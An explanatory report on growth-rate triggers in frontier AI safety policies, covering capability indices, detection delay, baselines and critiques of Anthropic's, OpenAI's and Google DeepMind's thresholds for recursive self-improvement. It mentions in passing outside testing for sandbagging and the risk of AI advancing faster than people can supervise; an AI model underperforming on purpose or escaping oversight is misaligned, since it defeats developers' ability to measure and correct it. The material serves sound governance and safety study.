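# Early-warning triggers based on estimated AI capability growth rates: design, detection delay and false alarms

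## What a growth-rate trigger is and why its timing matters

A growth-rate trigger is a rule that calls for action when the estimated speed of AI capability progress passes a stated value. Some AI developers include such rules in their safety frameworks, which are published documents in which a company names the severe dangers it expects from its most advanced models and sets out what it will do about them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such a document in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but laws in the European Union and California increasingly require them. According to a METR count cited in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability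 thresholds and eight give conditions for halting development.

Nearly all of these thresholds are level triggers, which call for action when a capability passes a stated value, however fast it is changing. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists "Critical Capability Levels", each the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. One level trigger fired in September 2026. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can find previously unknown security holes in many strongly defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. OpenAI's own rules then required stronger safeguards. OpenAI needed to examine only one model to reach that verdict, and it made no difference whether the model's predecessor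 was a month old or three years old.

A growth-rate trigger needs data from more than one model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats its threshold for automated AI research as met if, among other conditions, AI progress runs at twice the rate expected without AI's help. The same threshold also has a level trigger, which is met by models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a growth-rate trigger at five times the 2024 pace, but the company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

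Triggers also differ in what happens after they fire. Anthropic's earlier policy required it to stop training past a threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes how the company replaced that rule with more flexible responses.

### Two yardsticks, and how to read a speed from them

A speed needs a scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, gives each model a single score. Its makers had to get round the fact that benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, wear out: within a few years, sometimes months, the best models score close to 100% and testers move on to harder tests. An old model and a new one may have no test in common. The method for joining them up comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model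 has one capability number C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and that

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With α at 1, a model two units above the difficulty scores 88%. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known results, which in the paper came to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

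That fit doesn't use release dates, but when Ho and colleagues plotted the record-setting models against theirs, capability rose roughly in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. The slope of the line is the rate of progress. Two models are enough for a cruder estimate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, has 2.65 in its "high" setting. That is a gain of 1.05 units in 29 months, or a little over 0.4 a year. The difference between this estimate and 0.55 suggests how much the result can depend on the choice of models.

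The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, and the public index uses a different scaling from the paper's. A score of 160 therefore doesn't mean that a model is "twice as capable" as one scoring 80. The slope ratio, which is the slope after some date divided by the slope before it, doesn't depend on either choice. A change of unit multiplies both slopes by the same factor, which cancels, and a change of zero point affects neither slope. Anterola and colleagues note that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, are not directly comparable with Epoch's because AECI uses a different selection of benchmarks.

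The other yardstick, the time horizon, takes its unit from human work. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Horizons have grown exponentially, multiplying by about the same factor in equal periods, and the natural measure of speed is therefore the doubling time. If the horizon goes from one hour to four hours in eight months, it has doubled twice, and the doubling time is four months. For less convenient numbers,

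doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(later horizon / earlier horizon).

A shorter doubling time means faster growth. An exponential curve gets steeper on an ordinary graph, but its growth rate doesn't change as long as the doubling time stays constant, so a growth-rate trigger should not fire. To compare growth rates, one takes the logarithm, which turns the curve into a straight line whose slope can be treated like the slope of the ECI. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, growth speeds up by a factor of 7/4, or 1.75.

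The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability number predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit). In their formula, each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by about 40, so growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies it by about 7.6 a year. The horizon therefore doubles roughly every four months, which matches the figure in their footnote, although their main text gives five. Doubling the slope on the ECI would halve the time horizon's doubling time.

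### From a change in speed to a response

Nobody sees a change in the growth rate on the day it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's AI capability stands at 150 points on 1 January. It had been rising by 15 points a year, but from that day it rises by 30 a year. The developer judges 175 points dangerous.

| Date | What happens | Capability reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The rate changes | 150 |
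| 1 March | The developer finishes the first model built at the faster pace | 155 |
| 1 April | Testers finish running it on the benchmarks | 157.5 |
| 15 April | Analysts refit the trend, and the estimated rate moves up | about 159 |
| 1 May | With another model's scores in, the estimate crosses the alarm line and the trigger fires | 160 |
| 1 June | People decide what to do | 162.5 |
| 1 July | The measure takes effect | 165 |
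| 1 November | Capability reaches the dangerous level | 175 |

The detection delay is the time from the real change in the growth rate until the trigger fires, which is four months here. The lead time is the time from when the trigger fires until the danger arrives, which is six months here. Deciding and acting take two of those six months, so the new safeguards are in place four months before they are needed.

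The safety margin is measured on the capability scale rather than in time, from the level at which the alarm goes off to the level judged dangerous. The company chooses this margin in advance with a level trigger, but with a growth-rate trigger the margin is whatever distance remains when the trigger fires. In this case 15 points remained, and fewer would have remained if the estimate had taken longer.

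A trigger can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the trigger fires but the growth rate has not changed. A missed alarm occurs when the growth rate changes but the trigger does not fire before the danger arrives, so a long enough detection delay counts as a missed alarm. Whether an alarm is false depends only on whether the growth rate changed, not on what caused the change or whether a disaster followed. If progress doubles because a company bought twice as many chips, the alarm is not false, even though Anthropic's rule might not count the doubling because it depends on whether automated research is the likely cause.

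Each step in the table has its own source of delay. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, and outsiders may know only the release date. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it becomes available internally, and they point out that a company could postpone a release to avoid crossing a threshold. Testing takes time because each model needs several results. Ho and colleagues, for example, drop any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

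Even with diligence, the estimate lags because a slope is an average over a period. If the pace doubles halfway between two models, the slope between them is 1.5 times the old pace, so a trigger set at double the old pace would not fire until a later model arrived. Anterola and colleagues add that any such measure describes past progress. Developers built the newest model without its help, so if AI is driving the speed-up, the pace from now on is probably higher than the measured pace.

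### Why watch the speed at all

The usual reason is that AI may speed up AI research. Better models would help build still better models sooner, a loop called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic singles out AI research in its policy because acceleration there could make every other threat on its list, including biological and chemical weapons, develop very quickly. OpenAI similarly fears that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI also wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today".

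Faster capability growth shortens the warning that a level trigger gives. An alarm set 15 points below the dangerous level gives twelve months' notice if capability grows by 15 points a year, but only six months' notice if it grows by 30. Developers can recover some of that time by setting alarms lower. Google DeepMind (2025) describes applying safeguards before a critical level is reached, and in April 2026 the company added a set of lower "tracked" levels in certain domains to spot risks sooner. But how low an alarm needs to be depends on the growth rate, so someone still has to estimate that rate.

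A growth-rate trigger may also give earlier warning than a level trigger. Broad test scores can start rising twice as fast while each dangerous capability is still below its own threshold. In the invented example, the growth-rate trigger fires at 160 points, two months before a level trigger set at 165 would have fired. With a slower estimate of the growth rate or a lower level threshold, the level trigger would fire first. Automated research poses a further difficulty for level triggers. Anterola and colleagues think it is not yet feasible to trace how automated research would lead to specific harms, because it is unprecedented, so they propose a threshold on the observed rate of progress instead. They also argue that faster progress deserves extra precautions whatever its cause, because it makes the other risks arrive sooner.

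Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but in an essay of November 2026 he says he wants developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legal speed limits on recursive self-improvement. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) describes a period of 60 to 90 days in which developers could not use their frontier models to train the next generation, to leave time for safety testing and better security. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a sudden doubling of the pace took two to three months to detect under moderate noise, so a trigger could easily take as long to detect the change as the proposed waiting period would last.

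### A speed is harder to measure than a level

The main worry about growth-rate triggers is that the estimated rate is imprecise. It is the difference between two scores divided by the time between them, so the errors in both scores affect it. Suppose each score has a typical random error of 2 points. This hardly matters for a level trigger, since a score of 160 is still clearly below a threshold of 175. The difference between two scores, however, has a typical error of about 2.8 points (2 × √2, if the errors are independent). If the scores are a year apart, the error in the growth rate is 2.8 points a year, which is tolerable when the rate is 15. If they are three months apart, the error is about 11 points a year, and a doubling of the rate is hard to distinguish from random error. Waiting for more models reduces the error but lengthens the detection delay.

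When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, it reported one in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate, not to prove that one has occurred. A growth-rate trigger also needs a baseline, which is an earlier growth rate to compare with the current one, and someone has to choose which years it covers. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period. If the baseline period moves forward with the data, a steady acceleration raises the baseline along with the current rate, and the trigger may never fire.

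Capability levels are also hard to measure. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI has proposed industry-wide capability limits, with safeguards to be demonstrated before a model passes each one. It wants to base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and on other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, as reported in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published.

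Estimates of growth rate are less affected by one kind of benchmark error than estimates of capability level. Anterola and colleagues argue that a benchmark can show how fast capability is changing even if it misses important parts of real-world performance. This is true as long as the error stays constant. If a set of tests overstates every model's capability by five points, the slope is still correct. But if developers begin to train their models for those tests, the overstatement grows from one model to the next, and on the chart it is indistinguishable from faster progress.

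## Writing the threshold: multiple, baseline and duration

To make a growth-rate trigger usable, its writer has to settle the multiple k (how many times faster than before progress must run), the baseline rate that k multiplies, and the duration L (how long the faster pace must last). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a growth-rate trigger for automated AI research, but none has settled all three.

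### The wording and its revisions

Anthropic has changed its wording the most. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which gave a multiple of two and a dated baseline. Readers noticed that this could mean either that capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.1, from April, specified the first meaning. The difference matters because doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic's example is a baseline year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the "effective" scale of AI grows ninefold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so the scale grows 81-fold.

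The dates disappeared after version 3.0. The late April wording, which Anterola and colleagues reproduce, compares progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. Nobody can observe that rate, and if it is the only baseline, steady progress can count as a speed-up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to 7 without AI's help, but AI's help keeps it at 15. Progress is then more than double the expected rate, although the chart still shows the same straight line.

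The July revision, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), deals with this case. The threshold now requires progress at double the expected rate and also at double the fastest rate the company has seen, again without significant AI contributions, over at least three model generations. Anthropic explains in the changelog that a constant or slowing pace should not count, even if it would be much slower without AI, because the trend might then continue. The company wants to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" but concedes that this has been hard to put into operational terms.

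The revision made the trigger harder to set off. If three past stretches of progress ran at 10, 14 and 18 points a year, doubling their average puts the threshold at 28, while doubling the fastest puts it at 36. Anthropic also tightened the condition about causes. In April, the condition required only that the trend *could* lead to even greater acceleration if it continued; the July version requires that this seem likely. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applied the July version in early November, when it was still the latest. By then Anthropic was considering another update, to preserve human control over the development of frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

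OpenAI's trigger is older and comes from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025. The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the clause, which gives two ways for a model to reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement. The first, which OpenAI calls the leading indicator, is a level trigger, "a superhuman research-scientist agent". The second, the lagging indicator, is a growth-rate trigger. It fires if a model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is a generation that takes four weeks, which implies 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation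 and loss of control, but not for self-improvement.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has the loosest wording. Its trigger fires when people have used a model to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates", so an auditor would have to supply every number.

| Developer | Multiple k | Baseline | Duration L | Condition about causes |
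|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | 2 | The higher of the expected rate and the fastest past rate, both without significant AI help | None | Automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, and further acceleration seems likely |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 5 | 2024 | "Several months" | The model causes the improvement |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Substantially" | "Historical rates" | None | People have used the model to speed up AI development |

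### What each trigger sets off

Anthropic classes a model that crosses the threshold as "highly capable", and the main consequences are review and argument. The company publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model but is too heavily redacted for outsiders to judge its conclusions, Anthropic must give at least one external reviewer a nearly complete version. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days.

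If the trigger fires, Anthropic must delay development in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race where one competitor is careless, though it says it would strongly consider a pause.

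OpenAI's trigger has heavier consequences. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. For self-improvement, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards, but it must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

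Google DeepMind links its trigger to the third of its security levels.

### How much progress passes before a trigger fires

The multiple and the duration together determine how much extra progress a threshold represents. If progress runs at k times the baseline rate for L months, capability improves as much as it normally would in kL months. L months' worth of that progress would have happened anyway, so the extra progress is (k − 1)L baseline-months, where a baseline-month is the progress made in one month at the baseline rate.

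Growth at twice the baseline rate for 12 months produces 24 months' worth of normal progress, 12 more than expected. Growth at five times the baseline rate for 3 months produces 15 months' worth, which is also 12 more than expected. Anterola and colleagues derive this equality in an appendix and show that it holds for both linear and exponential capability growth. On a scale where the baseline is 15 points a year, each rule corresponds to 15 points more than usual.

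Total progress also matters for safety, though. The hypothetical developer in the previous section was at 150 points when the growth rate changed and judged 175 dangerous. If the pace doubles and the rule requires 12 months at that pace, capability reaches 180 by the time the trigger fires, two months after passing the dangerous level. If the pace rises fivefold and the rule requires three months, capability reaches only about 169 by the time the trigger fires. But people have had only three months to notice anything, and at 75 points a year the remaining 6 points take one more month.

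The wording of the duration also matters, because "double for a year" might mean that the pace averages double over the year or that it never drops below double during it. The table below gives the number of months until the trigger fires after the pace jumps from the baseline to a new constant speed, assuming perfect measurement.

| New pace, as a multiple of the baseline | Rule: average of 2× over 12 months | Rule: average of 5× over 3 months | Rule: never below 5× for 3 months |
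|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | never | never |
| 3 | 6 | never | never |
| 4 | 4 | never | never |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |

The two averaging rules fire on the same day if the pace at least quintuples, because each fires once 12 extra baseline-months of progress have accumulated. If the pace rises by less, only the twofold rule fires. The fivefold rule therefore never fires first, and the pace could stay at four times the baseline for two years, producing eight years' worth of progress at the baseline pace, without triggering it.

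A trigger that requires three unbroken months at five times the baseline rate takes three months to fire, however fast progress becomes. At ten times the baseline rate, capability gains 27 months of baseline progress beyond the usual amount before that trigger fires, compared with 12 for a trigger based on the three-month average. The average is therefore better for limiting how much capability is gained before the trigger fires, because it fires sooner when progress is faster.

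The match between the twofold and fivefold rules depends on two assumptions. The first is that "several months" in OpenAI's rule means three. If it means six, the rule corresponds to 24 extra baseline-months, twice as many as three months would give. The second is that the pace of 2024 equals the average pace of 2018–2024, the baseline in Anthropic's version 3.0. If 2024 was one and a half times as fast as that average, then five times the 2024 pace is 7.5 times the longer-run pace, and three months at that rate yield 19.5 extra months on the longer-run baseline.

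Anthropic's rule may also not specify a duration at all. Anterola and colleagues take the duration to be a year, because Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as the baseline would give in two. But the year may only be part of the unit of speed, just as a car can travel at 60 kilometres an hour without driving for an hour. The trigger also covers a doubling that Anthropic only expects, so the company can act before the data are complete.

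In a filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model. In that documentation, dated one day earlier, the company said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. Zinner thinks both can be true, since the documentation concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

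An expectation clause removes the wait, but it gives outsiders little to check. It also fits poorly with the duties that follow from crossing the threshold. Anthropic's external-review duty applies to a model that the company concludes has crossed the threshold, but in November the company based its finding on future models. Only the rules on delay clearly cover a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop".

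### A rule that outsiders could calculate

Anterola and colleagues looked for a threshold that all three companies had in effect already accepted. They chose the one that requires the most advanced AI to trigger, reasoning that a company committed to acting at a lower speed can't object to acting at a higher one. This was OpenAI's fivefold speed, with "several months" read as three. Google DeepMind's wording is compatible with it because "substantially" doesn't specify an amount.

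They then made the rule computable. Let Cₙ be the capability score of a company's nth record-setting model, meaning one that outscores everything the company released before, and let tₙ be its release date. The rate of progress at that model is

rₙ = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋₁) / (tₙ − tₙ₋₁),

and the trigger fires if rₙ is at least five times the baseline rate r₀ and the two releases are at least three months apart. The baseline r₀ is the slope of a line through the company's own earlier scores. They propose the Epoch Capabilities Index as the scale, partly because the alternative, METR's time horizon, was running out of hard tasks by May 2026.

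With a baseline of 15 points a year, five times the baseline is 75 points a year. To reach that rate, a model released three months after its predecessor would have to beat it by 18.75 points. A typical error of a few points in each score wouldn't easily produce a gap that large.

A company that releases models every few weeks would never satisfy the three-month condition, so Anterola and colleagues allow a comparison with the most recent record-setting model that is at least three months old. This comparison is enough if progress is steady or speeding up. If progress has begun to slow, comparing with still older models may give a higher rate, so the analyst has to check those too.

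The rule has no matching provision for slow releases. If a company releases models six months apart, the new one must gain 37.5 points to fire the trigger. That is five times the baseline rate for six months, or 24 baseline-months of extra progress. In practice, the release schedule determines L, and a slower schedule allows more progress before the trigger can fire.

Anterola and colleagues calculated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was at about 2.7 times the baseline, well short of five. The formula also doesn't identify the cause of a speed-up. To see whether AI was responsible, they suggest checking whether scores on tests of AI research skills have also accelerated, and whether the computing power used for training and experiments has departed from its own trend, in which case extra hardware might explain the change.

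### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Anterola and colleagues would fit the baseline to either 2018–2024 or 2024 alone. The longer period gives a more precise slope. If progress had already sped up by 2024, the shorter period gives a somewhat higher slope, which makes the trigger harder to set off. Either period works as long as it stays fixed.

Suppose the rate of progress doubles every year, and the rule compares the current rate with the average of the past 12 months. If the current rate is R, the rate a year ago was R/2. The average over a year of steady exponential growth between those two values is

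(R − R/2) / ln 2 ≈ 0.72R,

and the ratio of the current rate to that average is 1/0.72, or about 1.39. It was 1.39 last year and will be 1.39 next year. A rule set at two never fires.

| Years from the start | Rate, points a year | Ratio to the starting rate | Ratio to the past year's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 60 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 120 | 8 | 1.39 |

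Measured against the fixed starting rate, a twofold rule fires after one year and a fivefold rule after about two years and four months. Measured against the moving average, a twofold rule fires only if the rate of progress grows almost fivefold every year. A twofold rule that compares each year with the one before can also miss sustained acceleration. If the rate rises by 80% a year, the ratio stays at 1.8 and the rule never fires, although after three years progress is nearly six times as fast as at the start.

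A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because once the rate of progress permanently exceeds twice the baseline, the trigger stays on and gives no further information. The trigger's designers can address this by setting higher thresholds in advance, at five and ten times the same baseline, each with its own response.

Anthropic's current baseline is fixed in principle but has no dates. Only progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions" qualifies, so the baseline should stop moving once AI contributes significantly to research, but someone still has to decide when that happened. If the company judged that AI's help in 2025 was insignificant, a period of rapid progress that year would enter the baseline and raise the alarm threshold.

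The choice of baseline can determine whether a threshold is crossed. The most detailed measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an 11-week investigation of Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier rate covered March 2024 to October 2025, according to the thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A baseline 5% lower would have raised the ratio to 2. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, concluded from the findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, although the point estimate was slightly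 below it.

### Is OpenAI's threshold too high?

The LessWrong critic objects that OpenAI's clause fires too late, that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has fired, and that nobody can measure what it describes.

The critic calculates that about three years' worth of progress would happen before the trigger fires, assuming that "several months" means six and that the pace stays at five times the baseline once it gets there. But six months at that pace is 30 months of progress, not 36, and 6 of those would have happened anyway. A gradual climb to fivefold speed could add the missing 6, for example through two months at an average of three times the baseline. If "several" means three, the total falls to 15 months. The critic also cites Anthropic's multiple of two as the stricter standard. But a twofold pace for a full year is 24 months of progress, more than OpenAI's rule requires if "several"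 means three, so the higher multiple doesn't prove that OpenAI's trigger is late. The complaint is much stronger for accelerations between two and five times the baseline, which would never set off OpenAI's growth-rate trigger, however long they lasted. That leaves only the leading indicator, which the critic dismisses because it fires only when a model already does research better than the best humans.

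The complaint about self-certification is well supported. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, outside bodies had tested the model for biological risk, cyberattack skills and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), but the critic found no outside evaluator for self-improvement. Anthropic's experience suggests that outside evaluators can make a difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outside verdicts are still hard for the public to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations even for those who saw it.

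The critic is also right that OpenAI's clause defines neither a generational improvement nor a way to tell when two improvements are equivalent. OpenAI could commit to a definition based on time horizons, as the critic invites it to do. That standard would require very fast growth. From a baseline doubling time of 3.5 months, fivefold speed means that the horizon doubles every three weeks, and after three months models would complete tasks about 20 times as long as before.

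But the critic also suggests that measurement error might already be hiding a fivefold acceleration, citing Epoch AI's estimate of how fast pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, becomes more efficient. The estimate's 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the top is about 3.2 times the bottom. If an analyst had two independent estimates of that quality, one for the baseline and one for the present, and nothing had changed, the larger would still be up to about 2.3 times the smaller in 95% of cases. Noise could therefore easily produce an apparent doubling but not an apparent quintupling, which makes the argument stronger against Anthropic's multiple than against OpenAI's.

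This is one of the better reasons for a high multiple. Another is that a moderate speed-up has many possible causes, such as more staff or more chips, while it is hard to imagine a company making progress five times as fast by hiring. The choice of multiple also depends on the response. OpenAI's trigger leads to a halt, and a false alarm that stops a company's development does far more harm than one that obliges it to commission a review. A developer could defensibly use a low threshold with a mild response, a high threshold with a severe one, or both.

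But acceleration may feed on itself. The critic expects that a company that reached fivefold speed would quickly go on to tenfold and twentyfold. If the pace doubles every six months, it takes about eight months to go from twice the baseline to five times, and three more to satisfy the duration clause. In those 11 months, capability advances as much as it would in nearly four years at the baseline rate, so a measurement clean enough to satisfy everyone would arrive after most of the change.

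In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model, without waiting for proof that the model had them. The wording of the lagging indicator does not require OpenAI to apply the same standard to self-improvement, which would mean acting once it could no longer rule out a fivefold pace, perhaps many months before it could demonstrate one.

The critic would replace the growth-rate trigger with a level trigger. Development would halt once an independent body found that a model's time horizon had passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The critic admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary but wants a concrete commitment made in advance. This rule needs no baseline, multiple or duration, but it does require tasks long enough to measure a two-month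 horizon, and METR's tests were already short of tasks that the best models couldn't finish.

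## Estimating the growth rate from few and noisy models

Any "k times the baseline" rule compares two slopes, and analysts must estimate both from a small number of models. They usually collect test scores, convert them to one capability scale, keep the models that set a record when they came out, and fit a straight line through those records. Choices in these steps can change the estimated rate by 20% or 50%, which is a lot when the alarm goes off at twice the baseline.

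### From test scores to a slope

Ho and colleagues take some scores from tests that Epoch AI runs the same way for every model, and others from outside testers, whose set-ups often differ. If a model has results under several settings, they keep the best one. They then fit the sigmoid formula from the first section to all the scores at once. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so they fix both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1. Using a different benchmark for this makes very little difference.

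The next step is to keep only the record-setting models. This stops small, cheap models from pulling the line down, but it favours models with lucky scores. A model that scores too high by chance can set a record and exclude a slightly better model that scored too low. The effect on the slope seems to be modest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways, one of which replaced the record-setters with the main numbered releases of three companies, and reached the same broad conclusions each time.

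The pace of improvement looks unsteady over short periods, as in four successive records on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 points in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 reached 147.1 in mid-April.

| From | To | Days between releases | Gain in points | Pace, points a year |
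|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | o1 | 96 | 6.0 | 23 |
| o1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | 16 | 2.4 | 55 |

A line fitted through all four scores rises by 15.6 points a year, close to the 14 points that Epoch AI gives for the whole period since September 2024. The rate of 55 points a year between the last two models is mostly noise, because each score has a 90% interval 3 to 5 points wide and dividing by a gap of only 16 days magnifies the error. A minimum gap of three months, like the one Anterola and colleagues propose, would exclude that pair. It would keep the rates of 23 and 7 points a year, although the first is more than three times the second.

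### Why short windows mislead

The size of this error follows from a short calculation. Let m be the number of record-setting models a year and T the length of the window in years. Let s be the typical distance of a model's score from the true trend, whether because the test was inaccurate or because the model really was better or worse than the trend. If these deviations are independent, the slope of the best-fitting line has variance

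s² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where the tᵢ are the release dates and t̄ is their average. When releases spread evenly over the window, the average squared distance from the middle is T²/12. The window holds mT models, so the sum is about mT³/12, and

variance of the slope ≈ 12s² / (mT³).

The variance of the estimated growth rate falls with the cube of the window's length, because a longer window contains more models and spreads them over more time, and the variance depends on the square of that spread. Halving the window therefore multiplies the variance by eight and the standard error, its square root, by about 2.8.

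Suppose, for example, that s = 2 points, m = 6, the baseline is 15 points a year, and nothing has changed.

| Window | Models | Standard error, points a year | Range within two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 12 | 1.0 | 13 to 17 |
| 1 year | 6 | 2.8 | 9 to 21 |
| 6 months | 3 | 8.0 | −1 to 31 |

With six months of data, the estimated growth rate can be near zero or twice the true rate even when progress is steady. If the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, a slope fitted only to models released since the change will be two standard errors above the baseline when its standard error falls to 7.5 points a year, which takes about 0.52 years. The formula is rough for so few models, but a direct calculation roughly agrees. Three models at two-month intervals give a standard error of 8.5 points a year, and a fourth lowers it to 5.4.

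Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the analyst knows the exact baseline and when the pace changed. With both known, the estimate will still fall below the true 30 half the time.

The invented figures are close to the real ones. The 90% intervals around the four scores above imply test errors of roughly 1 to 1.5 points, and the scores lie about 1.4 points from the line fitted to them. Setting s to 1.4 shortens the wait only to about five months. More frequent releases don't help much either, since halving the standard error takes four times as many models in the same window, or a window 60% longer at the same release rate. Rules that use only one company's models have fewer data points. So do rules that use time horizons, because METR doesn't measure every model. As of its May 2026 update, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* had no figures for Claude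 Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

But a longer window makes the estimate slower to reflect a change in pace. Suppose that the pace doubles and an analyst always fits a line to the past 12 months of data. Even without noise, the fitted slope is 1.16 times the old pace after three months, 1.5 times after six and 1.84 times after nine. It reaches twice the old pace only after 12 months, when all the data from before the change has left the window.

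A one-off jump in capability can also look like faster growth. If capability rises by 5 points overnight and then continues growing at the baseline rate of 15 points a year, a line fitted to one year of data with the jump in the middle will show 22.5 points a year. This is a current problem because Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend.

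### One history, several growth rates

More data reduce the random scatter that the formula covers, but not disagreements about method, which can be large, as the time-horizon record shows. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster from 2024. In a note for METR (2026) nine months later, one of the paper's main authors estimated that horizons had grown about sixfold since publication, which is a doubling every three and a half months, and warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

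*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) re-estimated the trend on 228 tasks, up from 170. The table gives the doubling time in days for three starting dates.

| Models released since | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth rate on new tasks, relative to old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 | 196 | 1.00 |
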